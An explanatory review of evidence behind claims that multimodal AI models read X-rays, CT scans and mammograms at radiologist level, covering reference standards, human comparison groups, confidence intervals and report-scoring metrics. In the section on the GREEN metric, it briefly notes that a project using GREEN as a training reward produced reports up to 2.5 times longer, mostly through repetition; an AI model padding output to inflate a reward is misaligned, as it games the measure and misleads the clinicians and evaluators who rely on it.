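# Claims that large multimodal models read medical images as well as radiologists: the evidence and its limits

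## What does "expert-level" mean in medical imaging?

Large multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. Since 2023, researchers and companies have tested them on X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound images and mammograms, and some have reported scores equal to or above those of doctors. These doctors are usually radiologists, who are certified specialists in interpreting medical images. Doctors still training for that certification are called trainees or residents. "Expert-level" is the usual label for a good score, but what a hospital can learn from it depends on the task the model was given and on which people it was compared with.

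### What a radiologist does with a scan

Suppose an emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray for a breathless patient and asks whether the cause is pneumonia. The radiologist has to examine the whole image, including parts unrelated to that question. In the United Kingdom, under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), this means every image the scanner produced, including planning images and areas outside the target of the scan. The radiologist also judges whether the image is good enough to support a diagnosis and compares it with earlier scans, because a shadow that has not changed in five years means something different from a new one. The college wants the patient's imaging history to be available and recommends access to medical records and laboratory results. Missing or misleading details from the referring doctor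 can lead to a wrong interpretation.

This work produces a written report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that the report describe the findings, compare them with earlier examinations, answer the clinical question and end with a conclusion. The conclusion gives a specific diagnosis where possible and otherwise a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Under the British standards, the author should also explain any uncertainty, make specific recommendations, and leave out irrelevant findings that would only lead to unnecessary tests.

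Some findings, such as a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) or a badly misplaced tube, cannot wait for the report. The radiologist tells the treating doctor by phone or in person and makes a record of the conversation. Where software has contributed text, the British standards require a named human author to check it, approve it and answer for the final report.

### How a model gets from a picture to a sentence

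A language model works on tokens, small units of text that it handles as lists of numbers. To accept a picture, it needs the picture in the same form. Software first resizes the image if necessary and divides it into small squares, or patches. OpenAI's guide for developers gives worked examples for GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026 that uses patches 32 pixels wide. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 1,024 patches. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 would make 4,096, which exceeds the limit of 2,500 at the "high" detail setting, so the software shrinks it to 1,600 by 1,600 before the model receives it. (Another setting, "original", keeps the full size in most cases.)

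An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. In many designs, an adapter converts these lists into a form the language model accepts. The language model then takes in the image tokens with the user's question and produces its answer one token at a time. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes this combination of encoder, adapter and language model in several systems that draft X-ray reports.

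Encoding can compress an image heavily. MedGemma, a medical model that Google released in 2025, converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 tokens for the language model, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). That is one token for every square of 56 by 56 pixels. In an 896-by-896 image, a hairline fracture may be only a few pixels wide. The encoder can preserve some of this detail, but it isn't guaranteed to.

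CT brings a further difficulty because each scan is a stack of cross-sectional slices. Radiologists scroll through the whole stack and change the contrast settings, called windows, to bring out bone, soft tissue or brain. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google's researchers put three windows in the red, green and blue channels of a single colour image and trained on individual slices rather than three-dimensional volumes. They chose the additional CT and MRI slices using reports in which a radiologist had linked an abnormality to a particular slice, so a radiologist had already done the searching.

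### Three kinds of system, and a short history

General-purpose models are large multimodal models built for any subject, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. Their makers do not present them as medical devices. In the October 2026 version of its guide, OpenAI warns that its model is "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans".

A radiology-specific model is also a large multimodal model, but its developers train it mainly on scans and their reports. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Harrison.ai. Its developers first adapted a language model to radiology reports, then trained an image encoder on about six million image-report pairs to match scans with the text describing them, and finally tuned the combined model on question-and-answer conversations about clinical cases. Harrison.Rad 1.5 handles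 plain X-rays and mammograms, and no regulator has cleared it for clinical use. MedGemma fits neither category neatly, because Google adapted its general Gemma 3 model with some 33 million medical image-text pairs, but 32.6 million of them used patches from pathology slides.

Single-task systems, which are older, are image classifiers that look for one condition or a fixed list of conditions and give no free-text answers. Harrison.ai makes these too, and Mall and colleagues concede that such systems, however accurate, assist with only one of the mental processes that go into a report.

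Claims of parity with radiologists began with single-task systems. In 2017 a group at Stanford University claimed that its network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays at the level of radiologists. By 2022 a system called CheXzero had learned to detect conditions from radiologists' reports, without hand-labelled images, and Mall and colleagues rate its detection as expert-level. GPT-4 with vision brought image input to the general public in 2023, and researchers soon began testing it on medical picture quizzes. From 2025 the claims increasingly concerned general-purpose models. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (August 2025) found GPT-5 more accurate than GPT-4o on radiology image questions, though the gains were uneven. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, observed that companies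 frequently advertise "expert-level" ability when they launch a model. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor but "not quite ready for independent clinical use".

### The four tasks

Researchers compare models with people on four tasks, the most common of which is answering questions. The model receives an image and a question, often with a list of possible answers, and has to pick or state the right one. This leaves the model less to do than a radiologist, because the question directs attention to what matters and a list of five options, when provided, rules out every other diagnosis.

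Detecting a named finding means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Google's researchers tested MedGemma on five such conditions in two collections of chest X-rays and on three conditions in another collection. A model could be right about all five and still miss a broken rib that it wasn't asked to look for.

In spot diagnosis, the model names one final diagnosis from one or a few images. Datta and colleagues, for instance, told models to return a single diagnosis with no explanation or expression of uncertainty, and excluded cases with a broad differential diagnosis. This makes scoring simple, but it also removes the cases in which a good radiologist would list a few possible diagnoses and recommend a test to distinguish them.

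Report drafting is the task closest to a radiologist's actual work. The model writes the findings text, and a radiologist checks and signs it. Harrison.Rad 1.5 can also use earlier scans and the patient's history, but Mall and colleagues note that most radiology models cover a single type of image, overwhelmingly the chest X-ray.

| Part of the radiologist's work | Answering questions | Detecting a named finding | Spot diagnosis | Report drafting |
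|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the whole image | Seldom; the question points the way | Only for the listed conditions | Partly; the reader knows something is wrong | Yes |
| Comparing with earlier scans | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | With some models |
| Weighing the clinical question | When the question includes the patient's history | No | Seldom | With some models |
| Writing the report | No | No | No | A draft for a radiologist to check |
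| Phoning in urgent findings | No | No | No | No |

### Who the experts were, and who decided the answer

In a reader study, human readers and a model interpret the same images and are scored by the same rule. The result depends heavily on the reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the correct answer. A biopsy is a strong reference standard because a pathologist has examined the tissue. A later scan can also settle a doubtful finding. Other studies use a panel's consensus or the report a radiologist wrote at the time. If the original report is the standard, no model can outscore the radiologist who wrote it, because every disagreement counts as the model's error, even where the radiologist missed something.

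The choice of reference standard matters. Google's researchers scored MedGemma in two ways on chest X-rays from one hospital collection. One test used labels that radiologists had reviewed and dropped the missing and uncertain ones. The other kept the original labels and counted a missing or uncertain label as "condition absent". Using expert panels raises the problem of disagreement. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on patients from public hospitals, with expert panels setting the reference standard. Senior panels then re-examined 20 cases in which the first panels and the models had disagreed most.

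The human comparison group has varied even more, and some studies have used visitors to a website. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes an online picture quiz, the Image Challenge, and records how visitors vote. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, a version of GPT-4 with vision, on 945 Image Challenge cases published between 2005 and December 2023. The model got 63% right, against 49% for the website's voters. But the voters were not a panel of radiologists, and only 219 of the 764 cases labelled by image type were radiology images.

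*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 questions from the same quiz in October 2023 and March 2024, and recruited its own readers for comparison. The model scored 81.6% and a senior medical student scored 61.4%. Nine physicians, some certified and some still in training, answered only the questions in their own specialties, which did not include radiology. They scored 77.8%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. When the same physicians could look things up, as doctors do at work, they scored 95.2%. The study could therefore be cited to show that the model beat a medical student, matched physicians, or trailed them by almost 14 points.

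The label "expert" can also cover students and trainees. In *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an examination benchmark, the human baseline labelled "Expert (Pre-Licensed)" consists of upper-year medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, reported results for four board-certified radiologists and four trainees separately.

Certified specialists also differ among themselves. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (September 2026), radiologists of varying experience and four models sorted standard digital mammograms into five categories of suspicion. The radiologists' accuracy ranged from 57% to 67%, and the models' from 31% to 45%. A model that matched the least accurate of these radiologists would still be ten percentage points below the most accurate, yet a paper could describe matching either one as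 "radiologist-level".

### The steps of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with answers. Anyone can run a new model on a benchmark within days, which makes it useful for comparing models. However, the answers may already be in a model's training data, and the human baseline may come from people who answered under different conditions, as with the website voters. Datta and colleagues point out that "expert-level" claims typically rest on clean public datasets of common conditions with clear visual signs.

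A reader study is stronger evidence because it tests people and the model on the same cases. But the organisers pick the cases, and often remove the records and earlier scans that a radiologist would normally consult. Without them, both the humans and the model may score lower.

External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Scanners, patients and reporting habits differ between hospitals, and a model may have learned the peculiarities of one. MedGemma's developers trained it on X-rays from one hospital collection and reported results on two others kept out of development. For general-purpose models, outsiders can rarely confirm that the test data were not used in training, because companies such as OpenAI do not disclose what they trained on. Buckley and colleagues tried to get around this by testing GPT-4 on 35 quiz cases published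 after the model's training data ended.

In a prospective study, researchers fix their method first and then follow new patients as they arrive, so nobody can choose the cases afterwards. The test therefore includes blurred images, rare diseases, and many patients who have nothing wrong with them.

The most demanding step is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without the model's help and compare outcomes such as delayed treatment or death. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients benefit, since a doctor may ignore a correct output or trust a wrong one. Buckley and colleagues therefore argue that clinical trials of these models must also measure how users' behaviour changes.

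## How is performance measured?

All these kinds of study produce a score, and the same answers can score well or badly depending on the formula. The formulas are simple for yes-or-no questions. Written reports are much harder to score, and automatic scoring methods often disagree with radiologists.

### Yes-or-no answers

For example, a model might be given 100 chest X-rays, 10 of which show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and asked whether each one shows a collapse. True positives (TP) are collapses it flags, and false negatives (FN) are collapses it misses. False positives (FP) are films without a collapse that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are films without a collapse that it doesn't flag. The usual measures are calculated from these four counts.

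| Measure | Formula | Model A answers "no" every time | Model B flags 8 of the 10 collapses and raises 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all films | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 85% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.59 |

Model A reaches 90% accuracy because 90 of the films show no collapse, but it misses every patient who needs treatment. Model B's accuracy is one point lower, though it is far more useful. Balanced accuracy ranks Model B higher because it gives the 10 patients with a collapse as much total weight as the 90 without. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of patients. A doctor can't work out from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a flagged patient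 is to be ill, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition.

Several scores for written reports use F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct (8 of 17 for Model B), with recall, another name for sensitivity. F1 does not count true negatives, and models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistake. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 language models the text of radiology reports, without scans, and 614 questions, a quarter of which had no answer in the report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.72 and LLaMA 4 Maverick 0.71 on a version of F1 that counts shared words, but Sonnet gave a false answer to 12% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick to 23%.

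Many single-task systems give each film a number, and the user picks a threshold above which a film counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the condition gets a higher number than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two films with a collapse get 0.9 and 0.4, and three films without one get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The film with the collapse has the higher number in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Assigning numbers at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

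A chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no" has a single point on the ROC graph. The area under the straight lines joining that point to the graph's bottom-left and top-right corners equals the chatbot's balanced accuracy. A paper that compares this "AUC" with that of a system with graded output is comparing performance at one threshold with performance across all thresholds, which usually puts the chatbot at a disadvantage.

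Researchers mostly report plain accuracy for multiple-choice questions and spot diagnosis. Random guessing among five options gives about 20% accuracy, and some tests deduct marks for confident wrong answers.

### Small samples of cases and readers

Suppose a model names the right diagnosis in 15 of 50 cases. Its score is 30%, but another 50 cases of the same kind would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, takes the observed share p, the number of cases n, and z = 1.96:

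- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a model that gets 15 of 50 cases right, the 95% confidence interval has a centre of 31.4% and a half-width of 12.3 points, so it runs from about 19% to 44%. A rival model that gets 20 of 50 right has an interval of 28% to 54%. The two intervals overlap too much to call the second model better on this evidence. With 500 cases and the same 30% score, the first model's interval narrows to between 26% and 34%.

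The formula assumes that the cases are independent. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had board-certified radiologists judge 970 reports by a single model, ten for each of 97 X-ray studies. Ten reports on the same study provide much less information than reports on ten different studies, so the researchers computed their intervals with a method called the bootstrap. They drew whole studies at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recorded how much the result varied.

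A study that compares a model with four radiologists has a small sample of readers, however many cases they read. If the four score 70%, 78%, 84% and 88%, their average is 80% and their standard deviation is 7.8 points, which gives the average a standard error of 7.8/√4 = 3.9 points. With only four values, the 95% confidence interval uses a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval for the average radiologist runs from about 68% to 92%. A model that scored 85% would beat the average in this study but might well score below the average of four other radiologists.

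Radiologists differ in how many errors they count in the same report. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed ReXVal, a dataset in which six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in the same 200 chest X-ray reports. Pairs of radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 clinically significant errors per report. The most similar pair differed by 0.50 and the least similar by 1.37, so a study with two readers could have found close agreement or wide disagreement depending on whom it recruited.

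A small study may also find no significant difference between a model and radiologists simply because it had too few cases or readers to detect one. Jin and colleagues' quiz test, for example, found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the physicians, but that does not show that they were equally good.

The proper way to support a claim that a model reads images as well as radiologists is a non-inferiority test. Before collecting results, researchers fix a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. If the margin is 5 points, the whole 95% interval for the model's score minus the radiologists' score must lie above −5. A model that trails by 2 points would pass with an interval from −4 to 0 but fail with one from −6 to +2. Choosing the margin is a medical judgement, because a 5-point margin on sensitivity for a collapsed lung means accepting up to five more missed cases in every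 hundred patients who have one.

### Scoring a written report

Radiologists rarely describe the same film in the same words, so a report has no single correct wording. Most automatic scores measure how closely the model's draft matches a reference report, usually the one a radiologist originally wrote for that film. The result depends heavily on what the score compares.

- Reference: "There is a left pneumothorax and the heart size is normal."
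- Draft 1: "There is no left pneumothorax and the heart size is normal."
- Draft 2: "Left-sided pneumothorax. Normal cardiac silhouette."

Draft 1 differs from the reference by one word, but a doctor relying on it could send a patient with a collapsed lung home. Draft 2 is correct but uses different words.

**BLEU**, which researchers borrowed from machine translation, measures word overlap. Draft 1 shares 10 of its 11 single words with the reference, 8 of its 10 two-word sequences, 6 of its 9 three-word sequences and 5 of its 8 four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, with a deduction for drafts shorter than the reference. Draft 1 gets 0.74. Draft 2 shares two single words with the reference but no two-word sequences, so it gets 0.

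**CheXbert F1** uses a program to label both reports for 14 fixed categories, such as pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, and computes F1 on whether the labels match (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RadEval*). Pneumothorax is present in the reference and Draft 2 but absent in Draft 1, so Draft 2 gets 1 and Draft 1 gets 0. The labels don't record side or size, so a draft that put the pneumothorax in the wrong lung would also get 1.

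**RadGraph F1** compares the entities and relations that a program extracts from each report. Entities are body parts and observations, with each observation marked as present, absent or uncertain. Relations link entities, as in "pneumothorax, located at, left". The score is the average of one F1 for entities and one for relations, as *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) explains. Suppose the program finds five entities in the reference (left, pneumothorax, heart, size, normal) and three relations. Draft 1 changes pneumothorax from present to absent, which breaks one entity and one relation, so its score is the average of 4/5 and 2/3, or 0.73. Draft 2 shares two entities and no relations with the reference and scores 0.20. The false statement lowers Draft 1's score, but a mistake over the word "size" would have lowered it by the same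 amount.

Implementations of RadGraph F1 also differ in what they count as a match, as Xu and colleagues point out, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Harrison.ai has tried to fix the metric's weaknesses by adding synonym matching and a check for contradictions, and Mall and colleagues used the resulting score to evaluate Harrison.Rad 1.5.

**RadCliQ** uses a linear regression to combine BLEU, RadGraph F1, a comparison of CheXbert outputs and BERTScore (which compares words by similarity of meaning) into a prediction of how many errors radiologists would count in a report. A lower score is better. Draft 1 would still have high BLEU and RadGraph scores, so RadCliQ could only partly correct for them. It is also hard to tell from the final score what a report got wrong.

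**GREEN** uses a language model as the judge. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had marked up. It counts the findings that match and six types of error: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and an omitted change since an earlier scan. The score is

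GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors).

Draft 1 has one match (the heart) and one significant error, so it should get 0.5. Draft 2 should get 1. If the reports had agreed on nine normal findings instead of one, Draft 1 would get 0.9 despite the same dangerous mistake. Adding harmless text can therefore raise the score. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that used GREEN as a training reward and ended up rewarding reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

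**CRIMSON** (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), one of GREEN's successors, scores only abnormal findings. It gives each one a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is expected for the patient's age. The score is the weight of the correct findings minus the weight of the false ones, divided by the total weight in the reference, with adjustments for partly correct findings and for results below zero. If the pneumothorax counts as urgent, Draft 1 gets 0, the same as a standard "everything normal" report. A draft that invents an urgent pneumothorax on a normal film gets −0.5.

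RadMatch uses a language model in separate steps to list the findings in each report, pair those that describe the same thing, and help grade every difference. It then counts the significant errors and keeps a record for each one, which a radiologist can inspect.

| Score | Draft 1 (wrong, similar words) | Draft 2 (right, different words) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0 | 1 |
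| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| GREEN | 0.5 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | 0 | 1 |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 1 | 0 |

BLEU and RadGraph F1 rate the dangerous draft higher, and the same thing happens on a larger scale. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with a harmless variation. For each score, it used the cut-off that best balanced the two halves. BLEU classified only 19% of each half correctly and RadGraph F1 28.5%, while chance would give 50%. Harmless rewording evidently lowered these scores more than a dangerous change did. CheXbert F1 was close to chance, classifying 47% of the significant errors and 49% of the harmless variations correctly. GREEN got 53.5% and 41.5%, and CRIMSON 75% and 80.5%.

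Lu and colleagues also asked general-purpose models whether each difference mattered. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the significant errors but correctly accepted only 42.5% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91.5% of the errors and accepted 84% of the harmless variations.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Researchers usually check a score by testing whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the number of pairs of reports that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

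Corbière and colleagues collected or computed tau for many scores on four datasets. Three contain chest X-ray reports. ReXVal has 200, RadEvalExpert has 624 written by three models, and RadPref has 200, half from MedGemma and half from a GPT model. Three chest specialists marked RadPref. The fourth dataset, MetricEval-BodyCT, has 300 CT reports in which a language model planted errors. Its four board-certified readers worked in pairs.

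| Score | ReXVal (all errors) | RadEvalExpert (significant errors) | RadPref (significant errors) | MetricEval-BodyCT (significant errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist against another | 0.81 | not reported | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
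| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The ReXVal column is the most flattering and probably the least relevant. Its 200 reports are real reports about other patients, which researchers picked because they scored well on an automatic measure, and RadCliQ's developers fitted its weights to radiologists' error counts for reports of this kind. On RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the reports, RadGraph F1 and BLEU have essentially no relation to the number of significant errors. CheXbert F1 does worse still. Xu and colleagues found that on the same 624 reports it was slightly higher for reports with more errors. (Even the ReXVal figures are not settled, since Ostmeier and colleagues' paper puts RadGraph F1 at 0.47 there.)

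Pooling reports on different films also inflates tau. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found that longer reports in ReXVal tend to contain more errors, with a tau of 0.55 between length and error count. They therefore compared only reports on the same film and measured how often each score ranked the one with fewer errors higher. BLEU did so in 45% of pairs, CheXbert F1 in 59%, RadGraph F1 in 65%, GREEN in 74% and CRIMSON in 77%. When Corbière and colleagues made a similar correction on RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

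New scores tend to look best in their developers' own tests. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 test cases with specialists and reported that CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30, against 10 for GREEN, 8 for CheXbert F1, 5 for RadGraph F1 and 4 for BLEU. But Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, found GREEN ahead of CRIMSON in both their tests. One used 444 passages covering several types of scan and many parts of the body, which experts had rated from 0 to 5. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN reached 0.42 and CRIMSON 0.22. How well such a score works depends on which language model does the judging, and this is a likely reason for the conflict. Bologna and colleagues ran both methods on the same models, while Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON on GPT-5.2 and took figures for GREEN from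 its small released model.

The choice of judge also affects the error count. On the same ReXVal reports, RadMatch counted 1.46 errors per report with Gemma 4 31B as judge and 1.62 with GPT-4.1, so error counts from two papers are comparable only if both used the same judge. A simpler method can be about as accurate as RadMatch. When Corbière and colleagues just asked Gemma 4 31B for the number of significant errors, its agreement with radiologists was 0.81 on ReXVal, against 0.79 for RadMatch, and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, against 0.52. RadMatch's longer procedure does, however, leave a record that people can check.

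Agreement between automated scores and experts may also vary between countries. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compared scores with expert assessments of 40 reports from each of six hospitals. A useful score should fall as errors rise, so the correlation should be negative. For RadGraph F1, it was −0.27 in Lebanon and +0.21 in Germany, though chance could account for part of that gap because each hospital contributed only 40 reports.

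A cruder check of a metric is to score an empty report, the equivalent of Model A's constant "no". Schwartz and colleagues compared empty reports with those from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, on 150 X-ray studies. The empty report scored higher in 1% to 91% of the studies, depending on the metric. A claim that one model writes better reports than another therefore means little if it rests only on BLEU, CheXbert F1 or RadGraph F1. GREEN and its successors are more credible, particularly for comparing systems over many reports with the same judge.

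### When the old report is wrong

All the report scores discussed so far treat the reference report as correct and complete. Many simpler detection tests do too, because researchers often extract their labels from old reports with software. But a report records only what one radiologist saw and chose to mention. The British standards tell radiologists to leave out irrelevant findings, so a finding's absence from a report is weak evidence that it was absent from the image.

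In the example of 100 films, the original reports might mention only 8 of the 10 collapsed lungs. A perfect model would flag all 10, but two would count as false alarms, so it would score 80% for precision and 0.89 for F1. A model that missed only the same two collapses as the original radiologists would score 100% on every measure. RadMatch has the same problem because it counts an abnormal finding as an error if the reference does not mention it. So does the MedGemma test that treated missing labels as "condition absent".

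Missed and misreported findings in reference reports are common enough to affect results. Kontogeorgis and colleagues had radiologists check reports against the images and mark any with a clinically relevant error as inadmissible. Of the 97 original reports, written by doctors, 30 failed. The researchers then compared the automatic scores of the model's 970 reports with the radiologists' judgements. They used Spearman's correlation, which also measures agreement between rankings but tends to give higher values than Kendall's tau. GREEN reached 0.70, RadCliQ 0.48, RadGraph F1 0.37 and BLEU 0.27. CheXbert F1's correlation was −0.13, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.09, which amounts to no relation. GREEN's result is encouraging because it was achieved with imperfect references. But the cases all came from one public collection, and were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available.

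Scores that compare a draft with a reference report cannot detect errors the two share, such as leaving out the same tumour. RadRef, a score developed by Schwartz and colleagues, uses no reference. It uses MedGemma to estimate from the image how likely each of 69 findings is, with extra evidence from a second model's descriptions, and then checks the draft against those estimates. On ReXVal it preferred the report with fewer errors 73% of the time, about as often as GREEN. But it gave different scores to only 62% of the pairs, and counting ties as half right lowers its figure to 64%. RadRef also ignores which side a finding is on, how severe it is and whether it has changed. MedGemma can misread the image too, so RadRef avoids the radiologist's omissions but introduces MedGemma's mistakes. Having radiologists read the images again, or at least judge whether they would accept the draft, is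 slower but more reliable.

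## What do examination and quiz scores show?

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulties of scoring a written report because each has one agreed answer. The best-known claims that a general-purpose model has overtaken human experts are based on such questions. The strength of those claims depends on who the humans were and how much the wording of the questions hinted at the answers.

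### GPT-5 and MedXpertQA

Four days after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model had surpassed human experts on medical questions with images. The study used MedXpertQA, a benchmark of 2,450 text questions with ten possible answers each and 2,000 image questions with five each. The images include X-rays and CT scans, but also pathology slides, photographs, charts and tables. Questions labelled "reasoning" need several steps of thought, while those labelled "understanding" mainly test knowledge or recognition.

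| Questions with images, August 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70.0% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Understanding | 74.4% | 48.2% | 45.0% |

On the text questions the human baseline was 42.6%, and GPT-5 scored between 55% and 57%.

Zuo and colleagues took their human baseline from senior medical students and trainees who had answered the original questions while preparing for licensing examinations, not from people who sat the benchmark itself. Many questions had at least 500 responses and some had up to 238,000, so the baseline is a stable estimate. But these students and trainees were not yet licensed to practise or certified in radiology, and many of the questions come from more advanced examinations, including those of American specialty boards, the in-training examination for US radiology residents and the European radiology examinations.

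Zuo and colleagues also picked the questions for their difficulty, keeping 4,460 of the 37,543 they had collected. One of their filters used the Brier score, which here measures how far people's answers were from the correct one:

B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

N is the number of options, yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of people who chose option i. If 90% of people choose the right answer out of five and the rest split evenly, B is 0.0025. If 45% choose the right answer and 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% choose the others, B is 0.08. Zuo and colleagues dropped questions with low values of B, so the human baseline covers questions that people had tended to get wrong. A second filter removed questions that were too easy for a group of AI models. This lowered those models' scores, but it probably lowered GPT-5's score less, because GPT-5 did not exist yet.

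Wang and colleagues call the comparison group "pre-licensed human experts" in their abstract and "trained medical professionals" later. They also write that GPT-5 combines text and images in a way "even experienced clinicians struggle to match", although no experienced clinicians took part. They concede that the benchmarks reflect idealised conditions.

The same paper's results on VQA-RAD, a benchmark of questions about radiology images, attracted less attention. On 251 yes-or-no questions from it, GPT-5 scored 70.9%, GPT-4o 69.9% and the smaller GPT-5-mini 74.9%. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 26 to 29 points on MedXpertQA's image questions, but by only one point on this set, which contains only radiology images. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, published in March 2026 by some of the same researchers, reported that GPT-5 averaged 43.7% on questions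 about brain tumours on MRI. On one collection of mammograms, it got 52.8% of the questions about malignancy right. A specialised mammography system had reached 82.3% on the same collection, though under a different test procedure.

Wang and colleagues' example question shows how much the text can contribute. A man who has been vomiting has a CT scan of the abdomen. Hours later he has blood-stained vomit and crepitus (a crackling caused by air under the skin) above the breastbone. The right answer is a contrast swallow, an X-ray test that can show a torn oesophagus. GPT-5 chose it, but its explanation relied on the crepitus and the blood, both described in the text, and mentioned the scan only in passing, as a sign of pancreatitis. Scores on MedXpertQA fall when researchers remove questions that models can answer without the images.

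### The *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz

Models have beaten "physicians" by even wider margins on the journal's Image Challenge. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and ByteDance's Doubao on 272 cases that the journal had published between June 2009 and March 2025. Each case had an image and a short clinical description. The tests were run in 2025 through the ordinary chat websites. The models saw the image alone first and then the image with the text, and chose from five answers.

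| Model | Image alone | Image and text | Gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 47.1% | 89.0% | 42 points |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 88.6% | 30 points |
| Doubao | 42.6% | 71.0% | 28 points |

Sheng and colleagues compared these scores with 46.7% for physicians. Their abstract mentions 16,401,888 physicians worldwide, but that number is a count of answers given on the journal's website, about 60,000 per case, so someone who answered all 272 cases would be counted 272 times. As in Buckley and colleagues' test on the same quiz, the researchers did not recruit or check the people who answered.

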